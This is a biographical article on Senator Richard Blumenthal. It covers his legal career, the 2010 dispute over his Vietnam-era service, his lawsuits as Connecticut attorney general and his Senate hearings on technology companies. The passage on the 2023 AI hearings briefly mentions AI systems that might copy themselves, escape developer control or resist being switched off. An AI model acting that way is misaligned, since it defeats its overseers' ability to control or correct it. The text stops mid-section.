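# Richard Blumenthal: from Connecticut attorney general to Senate oversight of technology

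## Education, clerkships and early public offices, 1963–1990

Richard Blumenthal (born 1946) is an American lawyer and Democratic politician who has represented Connecticut in the US Senate since January 2011, after twenty years as the state's attorney general. In 2023 and 2024 he chaired the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, which held the Senate's best-known early hearings on artificial intelligence. He and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, also sponsor a bill to create a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that they were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 to hold a vote on the bill.

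### From Harvard to the Supreme Court

Blumenthal grew up in New York City and entered Harvard College in 1963. He graduated magna cum laude in 1967 with a degree in government, and was editorial chairman of the student newspaper, *The Harvard Crimson*. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, then on the Harvard faculty, guided his senior thesis on the failure of government poverty programs. Blumenthal then spent a year at Trinity College, Cambridge, on a graduate fellowship, and reported for *The Washington Post* from Britain.

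Much of the detail about these years comes from a May 2010 New York Times investigation, which the Honolulu Star-Bulletin reprinted as *Candidate's words differ from his history* (2010). By the summer of 1968, Blumenthal was special assistant to Katharine Graham, publisher of the *Washington Post*, whose son Donald he had befriended at Harvard. After Richard Nixon won the presidency that November, Daniel Patrick Moynihan became his urban affairs adviser, and Blumenthal joined Moynihan as a senior staff assistant. Blumenthal's first government job was in a Republican White House, though Moynihan was a Democrat.

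He started at Yale Law School in the fall of 1970, became editor-in-chief of the *Yale Law Journal*, and received his law degree in 1973. He then clerked for Jon O. Newman, at the time a federal trial judge in Connecticut, and in 1974–75 for Justice Harry A. Blackmun of the Supreme Court. Law clerks are recent graduates whom judges hire, usually for a year, to research the law in pending cases, summarize the parties' arguments and help draft opinions. Clerks see how judges reach their decisions, and a Supreme Court clerkship is among the most sought-after jobs for a new American lawyer.

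After clerking for Blackmun, Blumenthal became administrative assistant to Abraham Ribicoff, a Democratic senator from Connecticut. Blumenthal's Senate office describes the job as the equivalent of today's chief of staff. The congressional biography reproduced in Voteview's *BLUMENTHAL, Richard (1946-)* lists the dates as 1975–76. By age thirty, he had worked in all three branches of the federal government.

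### US attorney for Connecticut, 1977–1981

In June 1977, President Jimmy Carter appointed Blumenthal, then 31, US attorney for Connecticut. Connecticut is a single federal district, so its US attorney is the chief federal prosecutor for the whole state. The president appoints US attorneys, subject to Senate confirmation, and they work within the Department of Justice. They prosecute federal crimes and handle civil lawsuits in which the United States is a party. One of the better-documented matters from Blumenthal's term was a civil suit.

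His office's summary of those four years lists cases involving drug trafficking, organized and white-collar crime, civil rights violations, consumer fraud and pollution, but doesn't name any. The outcomes of two of these cases can be traced.

In 1978 the Olin Corporation faced federal charges in New Haven over illegal arms sales to South Africa by its Winchester division. Olin's lawyers argued in a brief that March that the responsible employees had come to believe the State Department was "winking" at paperwork that gave false destinations for the guns. The company pleaded no contest, which allows a conviction without an admission of guilt. Judge Robert Zampano suspended the sentence, placed Olin on probation and ordered it to pay $510,000, in effect the maximum fine, to charity programs in New Haven. Olin was the first American corporation prosecuted for breaking the arms embargo, according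 to Wikipedia's *Olin Corporation*.

In the civil suit, the federal government sued two companies, Solvents Recovery Service of New England and Lori Engineering, over toxic chlorinated chemicals in the drinking water wells of the town of Southington. The court opinion, published in the Environmental Law Reporter as *United States v. Solvents Recovery Service of New England* (1980), describes the government's allegations. Solvents Recovery allegedly took in used industrial solvents, extracted what it could resell, and put millions of gallons of the residue into the ground, using unlined lagoons for ten years. Lori, which made tools and security devices, allegedly dumped degreasing solvent into a lagoon about 250 feet from another well. The town had taken three wells out of service.

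The government relied on section 7003 of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, a 1976 law on waste. Under that section the Environmental Protection Agency could go to court when waste posed "an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. Few courts had interpreted it, and the companies asked Judge José Cabranes to throw the claim out on three grounds:

- The pollution had not crossed a state line, which they said a federal nuisance claim required.
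- The government had not alleged that they were still dumping.
- Some of the dumping took place before Congress passed the law.

Cabranes rejected all three on August 20, 1980. He agreed with the companies that section 7003 contained no standards for deciding who was liable, but held that federal judge-made law on nuisance could supply them. He read the section as aimed at dangerous conditions, so it did not matter that the dumping had stopped or had begun before the law existed.

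That ruling let the case go ahead but did not find that either company had polluted anything. The remedy took much longer. In July 1994 the Justice Department filed a proposed consent decree, a settlement that a judge can enforce as a court order (Department of Justice, *Lodging of Consent Decree*, 1994). The Department of Justice's *Agreements Ensure Funding for Cleanup of Connecticut Superfund Site* (2008) presented three more settlements that year as securing the money for the cleanup. The State of Connecticut, with Blumenthal by then its attorney general, joined those settlements. It is hard to tell how much of the 1980 victory was personally his, because the opinion also lists an assistant US attorney and a lawyer from the Justice Department in Washington as counsel, and a US attorney's name routinely goes on his office's cases.

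### Private practice and the state legislature

Blumenthal left the post in November 1981 and became a partner at the law firm Cummings & Lockwood and later at Silver, Golub & Sandak. In December 1982 he founded and chaired the Citizens Crime Commission of Connecticut, a private nonprofit. From 1981 to 1986 he also volunteered as a lawyer for the NAACP Legal Defense Fund.

Through that volunteer work, Blumenthal represented Joseph Green Brown, a prisoner on Florida's death row. He won a stay 15 hours before the scheduled execution, and then a new trial. Brown's conviction turned out to be wrongful. Blumenthal, a former prosecutor, later testified before Connecticut's legislature in favor of abolishing the state's death penalty.

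Blumenthal served in the Connecticut House of Representatives for the 145th district and then in the state Senate for the 27th, succeeding Anthony Truglia in both seats. He probably entered the House in 1984 and the Senate in 1987, the years given by his own office, Voteview and the Connecticut Historical Society's *Richard Blumenthal*. Other accounts have him winning the Senate seat in 1986 and start his House term in 1985, which is probably when his first full term began. The most exact dates available are April 11, 1984, and November 4, 1987. Neither is when a regular term begins, and he entered the Senate through a special election to fill a vacancy. Accounts also differ on whether his Senate service ended in 1990 or 1991, depending on whether they count the last days before he took office as attorney general in January 1991, having won the election two months earlier.

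### Marine Corps Reserve service and the 2010 dispute

Blumenthal served in the Marine Corps Reserve from 1970 to 1976, entirely in the United States, and left as a sergeant with an honorable discharge.

Before enlisting, Blumenthal received at least five draft deferments. Two covered his undergraduate years and a third his time at Cambridge. In 1968 President Lyndon Johnson abolished nearly all deferments for graduate students. That summer Blumenthal, then working for Graham, received an occupational deferment, a rare status for men whose civilian work supposedly served the national interest. In the draft lottery of December 1, 1969, he drew number 152, and men in his group with numbers as high as 195 were called. He obtained a second occupational deferment in February 1970 and joined the Marine Reserve in April.

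People still disagree about how to interpret Blumenthal's move from a draft deferment to the Marine Reserve. David Curry, a scholar of the Vietnam draft who examined his file for the *Times*, said the military was not activating the Reserves for Vietnam and that people saw them as a shelter for privileged young men. Blumenthal's 2010 campaign manager, Mindy Myers, answered that he had enlisted while still eligible for a deferment and had completed six months at Parris Island, the Marine training base, as well as his years in the Reserve. These accounts can both be true, because he held a deferment when he enlisted but could not count on keeping it as the Nixon administration grew uneasy about occupational deferments. His units, in Washington and New Haven, held part-time drills and did local work such as repairing a campground and collecting toys for children.

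The dispute broke out in May 2010, when the *Times* published its investigation during Blumenthal's first, successful Senate campaign. His Republican opponent, Linda McMahon, acknowledged that her campaign had given the *Times* the story, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Richard Blumenthal Vietnam 'misstatements'*. The central quotation came from a March 2008 ceremony in Norwalk, where Blumenthal spoke of a lesson learned since "the days that I served in Vietnam." At a 2003 rally for military families in Bridgeport, he had said, "When we returned, we saw nothing like this." Greenberg (2018), in *Donald Trump*, a review for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that he made a similar remark at a 2007 Memorial Day parade in Milford, and counted three public events at which he said or implied that he had been in Vietnam.

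He also described his service correctly at times. Earlier in the Norwalk speech, he described his time in the Marine Corps as service "during the Vietnam-era," and his defenders complained that the *Times* had shown only part of the video. In a televised debate on March 1, 2010, more than two months before the story appeared, he began an answer about Iran with "Although I did not serve in Vietnam."

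At a news conference on May 18, with veterans around him, Blumenthal said that he had "misspoken" on a few occasions, misplacing a few words, and that the errors were "absolutely unintentional." About a week later he said, "I have made mistakes and I am sorry." He conceded that he had not been as clear or precise about his Reserve service as he should have been.

The explanation that he misplaced his words fits what he said in Norwalk fairly well, since he had used the right preposition minutes earlier. It fits "when we returned" much less well, because changing a preposition would not make that sentence true of someone who never left the country. He also used a version of it at least twice, four years apart. At least eight Connecticut newspaper articles between 2003 and 2009 described him as having served in Vietnam, and the *Times* found no sign that he had tried to correct any of them.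 Blumenthal said he did not know whether his staff had tried, and that he could not keep track of everything reporters wrote about him.

Donald Trump exaggerated the episode in 2018, when Blumenthal was questioning Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh's credibility. Trump told rallies that Blumenthal had claimed to have fought in Da Nang with soldiers dying around him. FactCheck.org, in *Trump's Escalating Exaggerations on Blumenthal*, found no record of Blumenthal making such a claim. Greenberg assessed only the narrower charge that Blumenthal had "lied about his service" and rated it Mostly True.

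### What an attorney general and a senator can each do

The office Blumenthal won in 1990 resembles his earlier federal post mainly in name. A state attorney general is a state's chief civil lawyer. In Connecticut, voters choose the attorney general, rather than the president or governor, and other officials prosecute most crimes. The attorney general can investigate a company under powers granted by state statutes, sue it in the state's name, and ask a judge to stop a practice or impose a penalty. Very often the suit ends in a settlement, with the company paying money or changing its conduct on terms a court can enforce. One person can start this process, but the attorney general must rely on existing laws and be ready to persuade a judge. A single state's case also has limited reach, so attorneys general often join forces in multistate actions.

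A senator can help write national laws, including ones that create new duties, and vote on the people chosen to run federal agencies and courts. But each senator has only one of 100 votes, and most bills need 60 to pass the Senate. A senator also cannot sue a company on the public's behalf, fine it or sign a settlement with it.

Senators also investigate, and much depends on which party holds the majority. Each committee and subcommittee has a chair from the majority party, who calls its hearings and largely decides their subjects. The ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, can question witnesses, write letters and publish findings but does not control the agenda. The chair's power to subpoena documents or testimony varies. Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate*, a law firm's briefing on the November 2026 elections, explains that most Senate committees, including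 Judiciary, require either the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote for a subpoena. The chair of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, part of the Homeland Security committee, can issue one alone after notifying the ranking member. Committees can rewrite these rules when a new Congress begins.

On November 11, 2026, Aaron Reitz, a US attorney in Texas, posted a letter that appeared to open an investigation of Blumenthal over a congressional inquiry into corporate donors to President Trump's projects. In his reply, Blumenthal (2026) described himself as the "incoming Chair" of the investigations subcommittee and told Reitz to preserve his correspondence with the White House. He gave Reitz until 6 p.m. the next day to confirm that he would. Blumenthal signed the reply as ranking member, a position that does not let him enforce such a demand alone. Under the current rules,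 he would gain the power to subpoena those records when Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027.

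## Lawsuits and settlements as Connecticut attorney general, 1991–2011

Blumenthal took office in January 1991 and won re-election four times. *Statutory Responsibility*, from the Connecticut Attorney General's Office, describes two jobs, protecting the public interest in civil cases and acting as lawyer to every state agency. Some of the suits associated with him therefore began with a state agency's own complaint.

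His main tool against companies was the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In August 2008, he sued the mortgage lender Countrywide Financial, alleging that it had pushed people into loans they could not afford. He sought repayment for borrowers and fines of up to $5,000 for each violation of the act and up to $100,000 for each violation of state banking law. Per-violation fines give a company with thousands of customers a strong reason to settle. He could also subpoena a company's records before deciding whether to sue, and he announced many of these steps to the press as he took them.

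### The limit set in *Blumenthal v. Barnes*

In 1999 Blumenthal sued Robin Barnes, the president and treasurer of Village Academy, a state-funded charter school in New Haven. He alleged that her lease and employment agreements with the school unfairly enriched her. A statute let him protect charitable gifts, but the school had received only about $8,000 in gifts, compared with roughly $490,000 a year in tuition payments from the state. To cover the state money, he claimed common-law authority, which comes from court decisions and tradition instead of legislation. He argued that his office had inherited this authority from Connecticut's local prosecutors when the legislature created it in 1897.

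The Connecticut Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Blumenthal in August 2002. In *Richard Blumenthal, Attorney General v. Robin Barnes*, Justice Zarella (2002) called the attorney general's office "a creature of statute" with no common-law authority. The legislature had created it mainly to save money on lawyers for state departments. The court did not decide whether Barnes had done anything wrong, and it noted other options, such as a suit on behalf of the education commissioner to recover misused state funds. Blumenthal said he would continue with a separate suit for the education department.

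The ruling did not affect his consumer-protection and antitrust cases, because those rest on statutes. It mattered more where no statute clearly covered a company's conduct. In those cases, including several of his internet campaigns, he had to rely on persuasion and publicity.

### Tobacco and the multistate model

The 1998 tobacco settlement is the model of a multistate action. Blumenthal helped lead a group of states that accused cigarette makers of deceiving the public about smoking. He argued that the companies should repay Connecticut for treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The companies settled with 46 states that November. Including separate deals with the other four states, the payments came to about $246 billion over 25 years, of which Connecticut expected about $3.6 billion.

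The settlement also banned cartoons in cigarette advertising, and Blumenthal could enforce that. In December 2007 he sued R.J. Reynolds over a Camel advertising spread in *Rolling Stone* that he said broke the ban. The company paid Connecticut $150,000 and agreed to end the campaign.

### Microsoft, 1998–2008

In May 1998 Blumenthal, 19 other state attorneys general and the District of Columbia sued Microsoft. The court combined their case with one from the US Justice Department. Microsoft bundled its web browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows, which ran on the great majority of personal computers. Its contracts kept computer makers from removing the browser. Antitrust lawyers call it tying when a company that dominates one market makes its customers take a second product.

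Having a monopoly is not illegal in itself, so the governments had to show that Microsoft had used unlawful means to keep or extend one. They argued that Netscape's browser threatened Windows, because if developers could write programs to run on a browser, it would matter less which operating system a computer had. Microsoft, they said, had set out to prevent this.

The case then went through four stages:

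- **June 2000.** Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson, who had already ruled that Microsoft broke antitrust law, ordered the company to split in two, with Windows in one company and its other software in the second.
- **June 2001.** A federal appeals court upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, but threw out the break-up order. It faulted Jackson for holding no hearing on the remedy and for talking privately to reporters. It also sent the tying claim back, under a test that was harder for the governments to meet, and assigned the case to a new judge.
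- **November 2001.** The Justice Department, by then under President George W. Bush, settled. It had already given up on both the break-up and the tying claim. Nine states joined the settlement. Connecticut, eight other states and the District of Columbia held out.
- **November 2002.** Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly rejected most of what the holdouts wanted and gave them a judgment that closely followed the federal settlement.

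The settlement let computer makers install rival programs and hide Microsoft's icons, and it required Microsoft to share technical information with competitors. Blumenthal and the other holdouts thought these terms were too weak. They wanted Microsoft to license a version of Windows without its "middleware", the browsers, media players and similar programs on which other software can run. That would have undone the bundling, whereas the settlement left Internet Explorer's code in Windows and made it easier to install a rival browser alongside it.

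The states proved that Microsoft had broken the law but lost most of the argument over remedies. Blumenthal continued to pursue the case, and in August 2007 Connecticut, five other states and the District of Columbia told the court that the remedies had not done enough to reduce Microsoft's monopoly. The following January, Kollar-Kotelly extended much of the judgment by two years, mainly because Microsoft was late with the technical documents it owed its competitors, a much narrower reason than the one the states had given.

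### MySpace and Facebook, 2006–2009

Blumenthal turned to social networks in 2006, when MySpace was the largest. That March he linked more than seven sexual assaults in Connecticut to contacts made on the site. MySpace added a link to free blocking software at his urging, and in May he complained that parents would have trouble finding it.

Blumenthal and Roy Cooper, North Carolina's attorney general, led the states through nearly two years of talks with MySpace. On January 14, 2008, the company signed an agreement with 49 states and the District of Columbia. The text, which appears in the Internet Safety Technical Task Force's *Joint Statement on Key Principles of Social Networking Safety* (2008), separates changes MySpace was already making from ones it planned. MySpace was already making the profiles of users under 16 private automatically, requiring adults to know a child's last name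 or email address to add the child as a friend, and removing the profiles of registered sex offenders it identified. Its plans included making the profiles of 16- and 17-year-olds private by default and creating a registry where parents could list a child's email address to keep the child from joining.

Facebook signed a similar agreement on May 8. According to the Alaska Department of Law's *Attorney Generals of 49 States Announce Agreement with Facebook* (2008), Facebook staff would review a user's profile the first time the user tried to change their listed age, and the site would warn children who were about to give personal information to an unknown adult. The Associated Press (2008) reported more than 40 new safeguards in all, including a ban on convicted sex offenders and limits on older users' searches for people under 18.

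Most of these protections depended on children giving their true age. A 12-year-old who signed up as 19 got none of the settings for minors. Blumenthal knew this, and told Government Technology that "our ultimate goal is age and identity verification technology." Both companies agreed to join a task force that would look into the technology, but neither promised to adopt it.

Facebook and MySpace both accepted deadlines for handling complaints. Facebook's agreement with the attorneys general, the *Joint Statement on Key Principles of Social Networking Sites Safety* (2008), committed the site to using its best efforts to acknowledge a complaint within 24 hours, and to reporting back within 72 hours on what it had done. For two years, an independent examiner, paid by the company and approved by the attorneys general, would check and report on its handling of complaints. MySpace accepted the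 same terms. Neither company's statement set a fine for missing a deadline, and the examiner's job did not include measuring harm. The examiner's reports could show whether the sites were answering complaints on time, but not whether fewer adults were approaching children. That would have required figures on contacts and offenses from before and after the changes.

The Internet Safety Technical Task Force issued its final report, *Enhancing Child Safety and Online Technologies*, at the end of 2008. Its conclusions were awkward for the attorneys general who had asked for the task force. The task force found that bullying and harassment, usually by other young people, were the most frequent threats to minors, and that social networks were not the most common place for sexual solicitation. In the criminal cases studied by researchers, the victims were typically teenagers who knew they were meeting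 an adult man for sex. The task force found no single technical fix and advised the attorneys general against endorsing any one technology.

In *CT Attorney General Calls Social Networking Report "Step Forward"* (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, 2009), Blumenthal called the task force's report a step forward but said that it "downplays the threat of predators" and that its research was outdated or inadequate. He had a point about the research, since the task force itself acknowledged that much of the research on criminal cases predated social networks. MySpace and Facebook were also members of the task force, although a Harvard center directed it and a separate board of researchers reviewed the evidence. His claim that the report had identified 40 technologies that could make sites safer now was weaker. The task force had received 40 submissions from vendors and others, and it warned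 that almost all of them raised privacy and security problems.

Three weeks later, MySpace answered a subpoena from Blumenthal's office by saying that it had identified about 90,000 registered sex offenders on the site over two years, 40,000 more than it had previously acknowledged. The Connecticut Attorney General's Office's *CT, NC Attorneys General Say MySpace Response To Subpoena Reveals 90,000 Registered* (2009) presented this as powerful evidence against the task force's report. The new figure shows that the company's earlier count was far too low, but not how many of the 90,000 had contacted a child, which was the question on which the task force had asked police and companies to give researchers more data. The figure also came from MySpace's own screening, so a better search would have raised it.

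States have since acted together against social media companies on a much larger scale. The Greenwich Free Press' *CT Attorney General Tong Announces Landmark $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement with Meta* reports a deal between 51 attorneys general and Facebook's parent company over claims that the company designed Instagram to be addictive and misled the public about safety. The 2008 agreements, by contrast, were statements of shared principles and included no payment to the states.

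### Craigslist and Section 230

In March 2008 Blumenthal wrote to lawyers for Craigslist, the classified advertising site, demanding that it stop running "erotic services" ads, which he said promoted prostitution. That year the company agreed with him and about 40 other attorneys general to charge for such ads by credit card, so that police could trace the people who placed them. Blumenthal later said the ads continued in code words. In 2009 Craigslist replaced the category with an "adult services" section. *Attorney General Seeks Details Of Craigslist Effort* (2009), from the Connecticut Attorney General's Office, records that he asked how the company would screen ads there. In May 2010 he subpoenaed Craigslist on behalf of 39 states to find out how it reviewed the ads and how much it earned from them.

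He did not sue, probably because of Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of material that someone else posts. If a user places an illegal ad, the state can prosecute the user but generally can't hold the site liable for carrying it. Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws, but it does not block federal criminal prosecutions or cover material that a site creates itself. It also protects sites that remove objectionable posts in good faith, so that a company doesn't become liable by trying to screen posts. In October 2009 a federal judge in Illinois relied on Section 230 to throw out a county sheriff's suit against Craigslist over the same kind of ads.

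On August 24, 2010, Blumenthal and 17 other attorneys general called on Craigslist to close the section, according to *Attorney General, Joined By 17 Other States, Calls On Craigslist* (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, 2010). They argued that Craigslist could not adequately block potentially illegal ads, the Associated Press (2010) reported. That month Blumenthal also called on Congress to change the Communications Decency Act, and in 2018 Congress narrowed Section 230 of the act.

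Craigslist gave in to pressure in early September, closing its US adult services section and putting up a black bar with the word "censored," according to the Associated Press' *Craigslist strikes adult services under pressure* (2010). In December it closed the equivalent sections on its sites in other countries, the AP's Stephanie Reitz reported in *Craigslist removes global adult services listings* (2010).

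Critics objected to both the method and the result. Reason's *Bullying Busybody for Senate* said Blumenthal had nothing but "sternly worded letters, indignant press releases" and self-righteousness. That description omits the subpoena, but it is fair in that no court ever ruled on whether Craigslist had broken the law. Techdirt's *Craigslist Shuts Down Adult Services; Says It's Being Censored* (2010) argued that the attorneys general had no legal basis for their demand and wanted publicity, and that the ads were already moving elsewhere.

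Blumenthal called the closure a victory against sexual exploitation and human trafficking. Within days he asked Craigslist how it would keep the ads from moving to its other sections (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Seeks Confirmation Of Craigslist Adult Services Closure*, 2010). On September 21 he led 21 states in asking Backpage, a competing site, to close its own adult section (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Leads 21 States In Calling On Backpage*, 2010). The Backpage campaign is some evidence for the critics' view that closing one section would send the trade to another site. The closure alone doesn't show how much of the trade moved or whether anyone was safer.

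### Health Net and Google Street View

In January 2010 Blumenthal sued the insurer Health Net, which had lost a computer drive with medical and financial records of about 446,000 people in Connecticut and had taken some six months to tell them. He could sue under HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, because Congress had given state attorneys general the power to enforce it the year before. He was the first to use that power. Health Net settled that July, agreeing to pay $250,000, provide two years of credit monitoring for the people affected, and pay another $500,000 if anyone turned out to have misused the data.

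In May 2010 Google admitted that its Street View cars had collected data from unsecured home wireless networks while photographing roads. Blumenthal announced in June that he would lead a multistate investigation, which more than 30 states joined. Google refused to let his office examine the data, and in December he issued a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena, to get it. He left for the Senate a few weeks later, before the case was resolved. His successor, George Jepsen, agreed to negotiate without seeing the data after Google conceded, for the purpose of the talks, that it included emails and web addresses. In 2013 Google paid $7 million to settle with 38 states and the District of Columbia, a very small sum for a company of its size.

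### The Lyme disease inquiry

In November 2006 Blumenthal opened his most disputed investigation, an antitrust inquiry into the Infectious Diseases Society of America. It concerned the society's guidelines for Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection named after a Connecticut town. The guidelines advised against long courses of antibiotics for patients whose symptoms persisted after treatment, and insurers cited this advice when refusing to pay. Patients' groups that believe in a chronic form of the infection wanted the guidelines changed.

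The society settled in the spring of 2008. In *Attorney General's Investigation Reveals Flawed Lyme Disease Guideline Process* (2008), published by his office, Blumenthal said that several guideline authors had undisclosed financial interests and that the society had kept out doctors with different views. The society agreed to have a new panel review every recommendation, and an ethicist chosen by both sides would screen the panel's members for conflicts of interest. A recommendation would stand only if at least 75 percent of the panel voted for it.

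*Final Report of the Lyme Disease Review Panel* (Lantos, Charini and colleagues, 2010) describes a review that included about 150 public submissions and an all-day hearing. The panel's eight members upheld every recommendation in the guidelines, all unanimously except one, which passed 7–1. They found that long-term antibiotics carried serious risks, including life-threatening infections and blood clots, and had shown little benefit in controlled trials. The panel split evenly only over whether to clarify a statement in the guidelines' summary about the need for laboratory tests.

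Critics saw the inquiry as interference in medicine by an elected official. A commentary in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* called it "politicization of health policy" and warned that it might discourage other medical societies from issuing guidelines. Dumler, Halperin and colleagues, some of whom had helped write the 2006 guidelines, said the society had settled because of the potential legal costs.

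Blumenthal answered that the investigation "was always about the IDSA's guidelines process -- not the science." The panel's votes don't refute that, because authors with undisclosed interests can still write sound guidelines. But he had also said that the authors improperly ignored or minimized evidence for chronic Lyme, and the panel found no overlooked data that would have changed their recommendations. He did not accept the report straight away. His office was checking whether the society had kept to the agreement, according to *IDSA Voting Procedures under Review by the Connecticut Attorney General* (2010), a post on a patient advocacy site whose author wanted a new vote on the laboratory-test statement.

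### Computers Plus Center and the charge of publicity-seeking

The case against Computers Plus Center, a small computer supplier, gave the strongest support to the complaint that Blumenthal sued for publicity. In 2002 the state's Department of Information Technology came to suspect that the company was deliberately delivering machines without all the parts its contracts required. The department began rejecting the company's bids, even when they were the lowest. In April 2004 the department sued for fraud and breach of contract and announced the suit at a press conference with Blumenthal and the chief state's attorney, Connecticut's top prosecutor. The company's other customers began canceling, and it closed in 2005.

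The jury rejected all but one of the state's claims and awarded no damages on that one. It awarded the company $18.3 million on a counterclaim. According to the court opinion, *Chief Info. Officer v. Computers Plus Ctr., Inc.* (Justia), this award was for a violation of due process, because the department had in effect barred the company from state contracts without giving it a chance to respond. The judge had already dismissed a separate claim over the state's public accusations, because officials have immunity for statements made as part of their duties. He then cut the award to $1.83 million, calling the original figure a "shocking injustice." The company refused the lower sum, and he ordered a new trial on damages.

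That trial never took place. In August 2013 the Connecticut Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the state does not give up its immunity from claims for money just by suing someone. The company should have gone to the state's claims commissioner, as Jepsen said in *Statement from Attorney General Jepsen on State Supreme Court Decision* (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, 2013). The state paid nothing on the verdict, but the court had not found that the state treated the company fairly, and the jury's rejection of the fraud claims stood.

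The award was against the department and concerned bidding, so it was not a verdict on Blumenthal's press conference. But the company's customers heard the announcement years before a jury heard the evidence, and winning in court could not bring them back. The department's refusal to give the company new contracts had also hurt the business, so it is hard to say how much of the damage the publicity caused.

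The case came up again during the 2010 Senate race. CT Mirror (2013) recalled that the *Wall Street Journal*'s opinion pages had called it "The Other Blumenthal Scandal," and that conservative commentator Ann Coulter had called him a "hyperactive, publicity-mad lunatic." Blumenthal defended both the lawsuit and his statements about it. He beat Linda McMahon that November with 55 percent of the vote.

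## Senate hearings and inquiries into technology companies, 2011–2026

Blumenthal entered the Senate in January 2011. He was re-elected in 2016 with 63 percent of the vote against Republican Dan Carter, and in 2022 with 57 percent against Leora Levy. His main committees have been Judiciary, Armed Services, Veterans' Affairs and Commerce. In 2023 he left Commerce for Homeland Security, where he chaired the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. He did most of his work on technology companies in two other subcommittees he chaired, one under Commerce and one under Judiciary.

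### Facebook, Instagram and "finsta", 2021

Democrats won control of the Senate in early 2021, and Blumenthal became chair of the Commerce subcommittee on consumer protection. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was its ranking member. That September, the *Wall Street Journal* began a series based on internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a product manager, had copied before leaving the company.

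Several of the documents concerned Instagram, which Facebook owns. Company researchers wrote on a 2019 slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." In other research on teenagers who had suicidal thoughts, 13 percent of the British ones and 6 percent of the American ones traced the desire to kill themselves to Instagram. Facebook answered, fairly, that the one-in-three figure covered only girls who already had body image problems, and that many teenagers in the same surveys said Instagram helped them. Surveys in which teenagers explain their own feelings can't establish that Instagram caused those feelings. But the documents showed that Facebook's staff had warned of harm while the company said little about it in public.

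Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, testified on September 30. Blumenthal told her that his staff had opened one Instagram account for a fictional 13-year-old girl and used it to follow a few accounts about extreme dieting. Within a day, he said, Instagram was recommending accounts that promoted eating disorders and self-injury.

Most people remember the hearing for another exchange, in which Blumenthal asked Davis, "Will you commit to ending finsta?" She said that finsta is slang for a second, more private Instagram account and not a Facebook product. He then asked whether she would end "that type of account." The clip spread quickly as an example of a senator who didn't understand the internet. Earlier in the hearing, though, he had correctly explained that finstas are secret second accounts that children often use to avoid their parents' oversight, and had said that Facebook's documents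 described them as a source of growth. He knew what the word meant, but his poorly worded question let Davis answer by defining it.

Haugen testified on October 5 that Facebook's leaders knew how to make its products safer but had put profit first. Her main technical criticism was of engagement-based ranking, which shows people the posts they are most likely to react to. She asked Congress to create a specialist regulator, open the company's data to outside researchers, and narrow Section 230 so that companies could be liable for what their ranking systems promote. Facebook replied, accurately, that she had worked there for less than two years and had repeatedly said she did not work on some of the subjects she discussed. These are reasons to give the documents more weight than her account of executives' motives.

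Blumenthal called it a "Big Tobacco moment" for the industry, drawing on his own lawsuit from the 1990s. The comparison fits the internal research but not the outcome, because the tobacco companies ended up paying the states under an enforceable settlement, while Facebook's concessions were voluntary. They came shortly before hearings. The company paused work on a version of Instagram for children three days before Davis testified. In December, the day before Instagram head Adam Mosseri testified, it announced a feature that prompts users to take a break. Mosseri proposed an industry body to set safety standards, but Blumenthal rejected the idea, saying self-policing depended on trust and the trust was gone. The following February, he and Blackburn introduced KOSA.

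### The Privacy subcommittee

The Senate Judiciary Committee set up its subcommittee on privacy and technology in 2011. The subcommittee oversees how companies collect, use and share personal information, how well privacy laws are enforced, and how new technologies affect privacy. Blumenthal chaired it in 2023 and 2024, with Josh Hawley as ranking member. The two agree on little outside technology, but they planned their AI work together and turned some of it into joint proposals. After witnesses at two hearings said Section 230 should not protect AI companies, they introduced a bill to exclude those companies from its protection.

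The subcommittee continued its work on Instagram in November 2023, when it heard from Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned to the company as a consultant. Béjar described an internal survey in which 13 percent of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days.

### Three hearings on AI, 2023

The first AI hearing, on May 16, 2023, opened with a recording of remarks that ChatGPT had written, in a voice that software had cloned from Blumenthal's Senate floor speeches. Blumenthal then pointed out that the same tools could have faked his endorsement of Ukraine's surrender to Russia.

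Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told the senators that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." He proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw a license from a developer that broke safety rules. He also wanted outside audits and tests of whether a model could copy itself or escape its developer's control. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, wanted a safety review before wide release, as for new drugs, and an agency to monitor products afterward. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed about the agency. She argued for regulating particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself, with the strictest rules for uses that could harm people most.

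Blumenthal asked Altman whether independent laboratories should test models and publish scorecards, like nutrition labels on food. Altman liked the idea. Blumenthal then brought up Altman's earlier writing on superhuman machine intelligence as a threat to humanity, but suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, "which is really my biggest nightmare in the long term." Altman answered about jobs, and Blumenthal missed a chance to press him on the larger risk. Altman named his own worst fear, that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, only after Marcus pointed out that he had not done so.

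At the second hearing, on July 25, Blumenthal spoke of systems that might resist being switched off and of "potentially even human extinction," according to his office's transcript, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. He had concluded that the country needed a new agency that would research countermeasures as well as write rules. Days earlier, seven companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Blumenthal praised the commitments as a start but called them "unspecific and unenforceable."

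The July witnesses gave him more detailed warnings:

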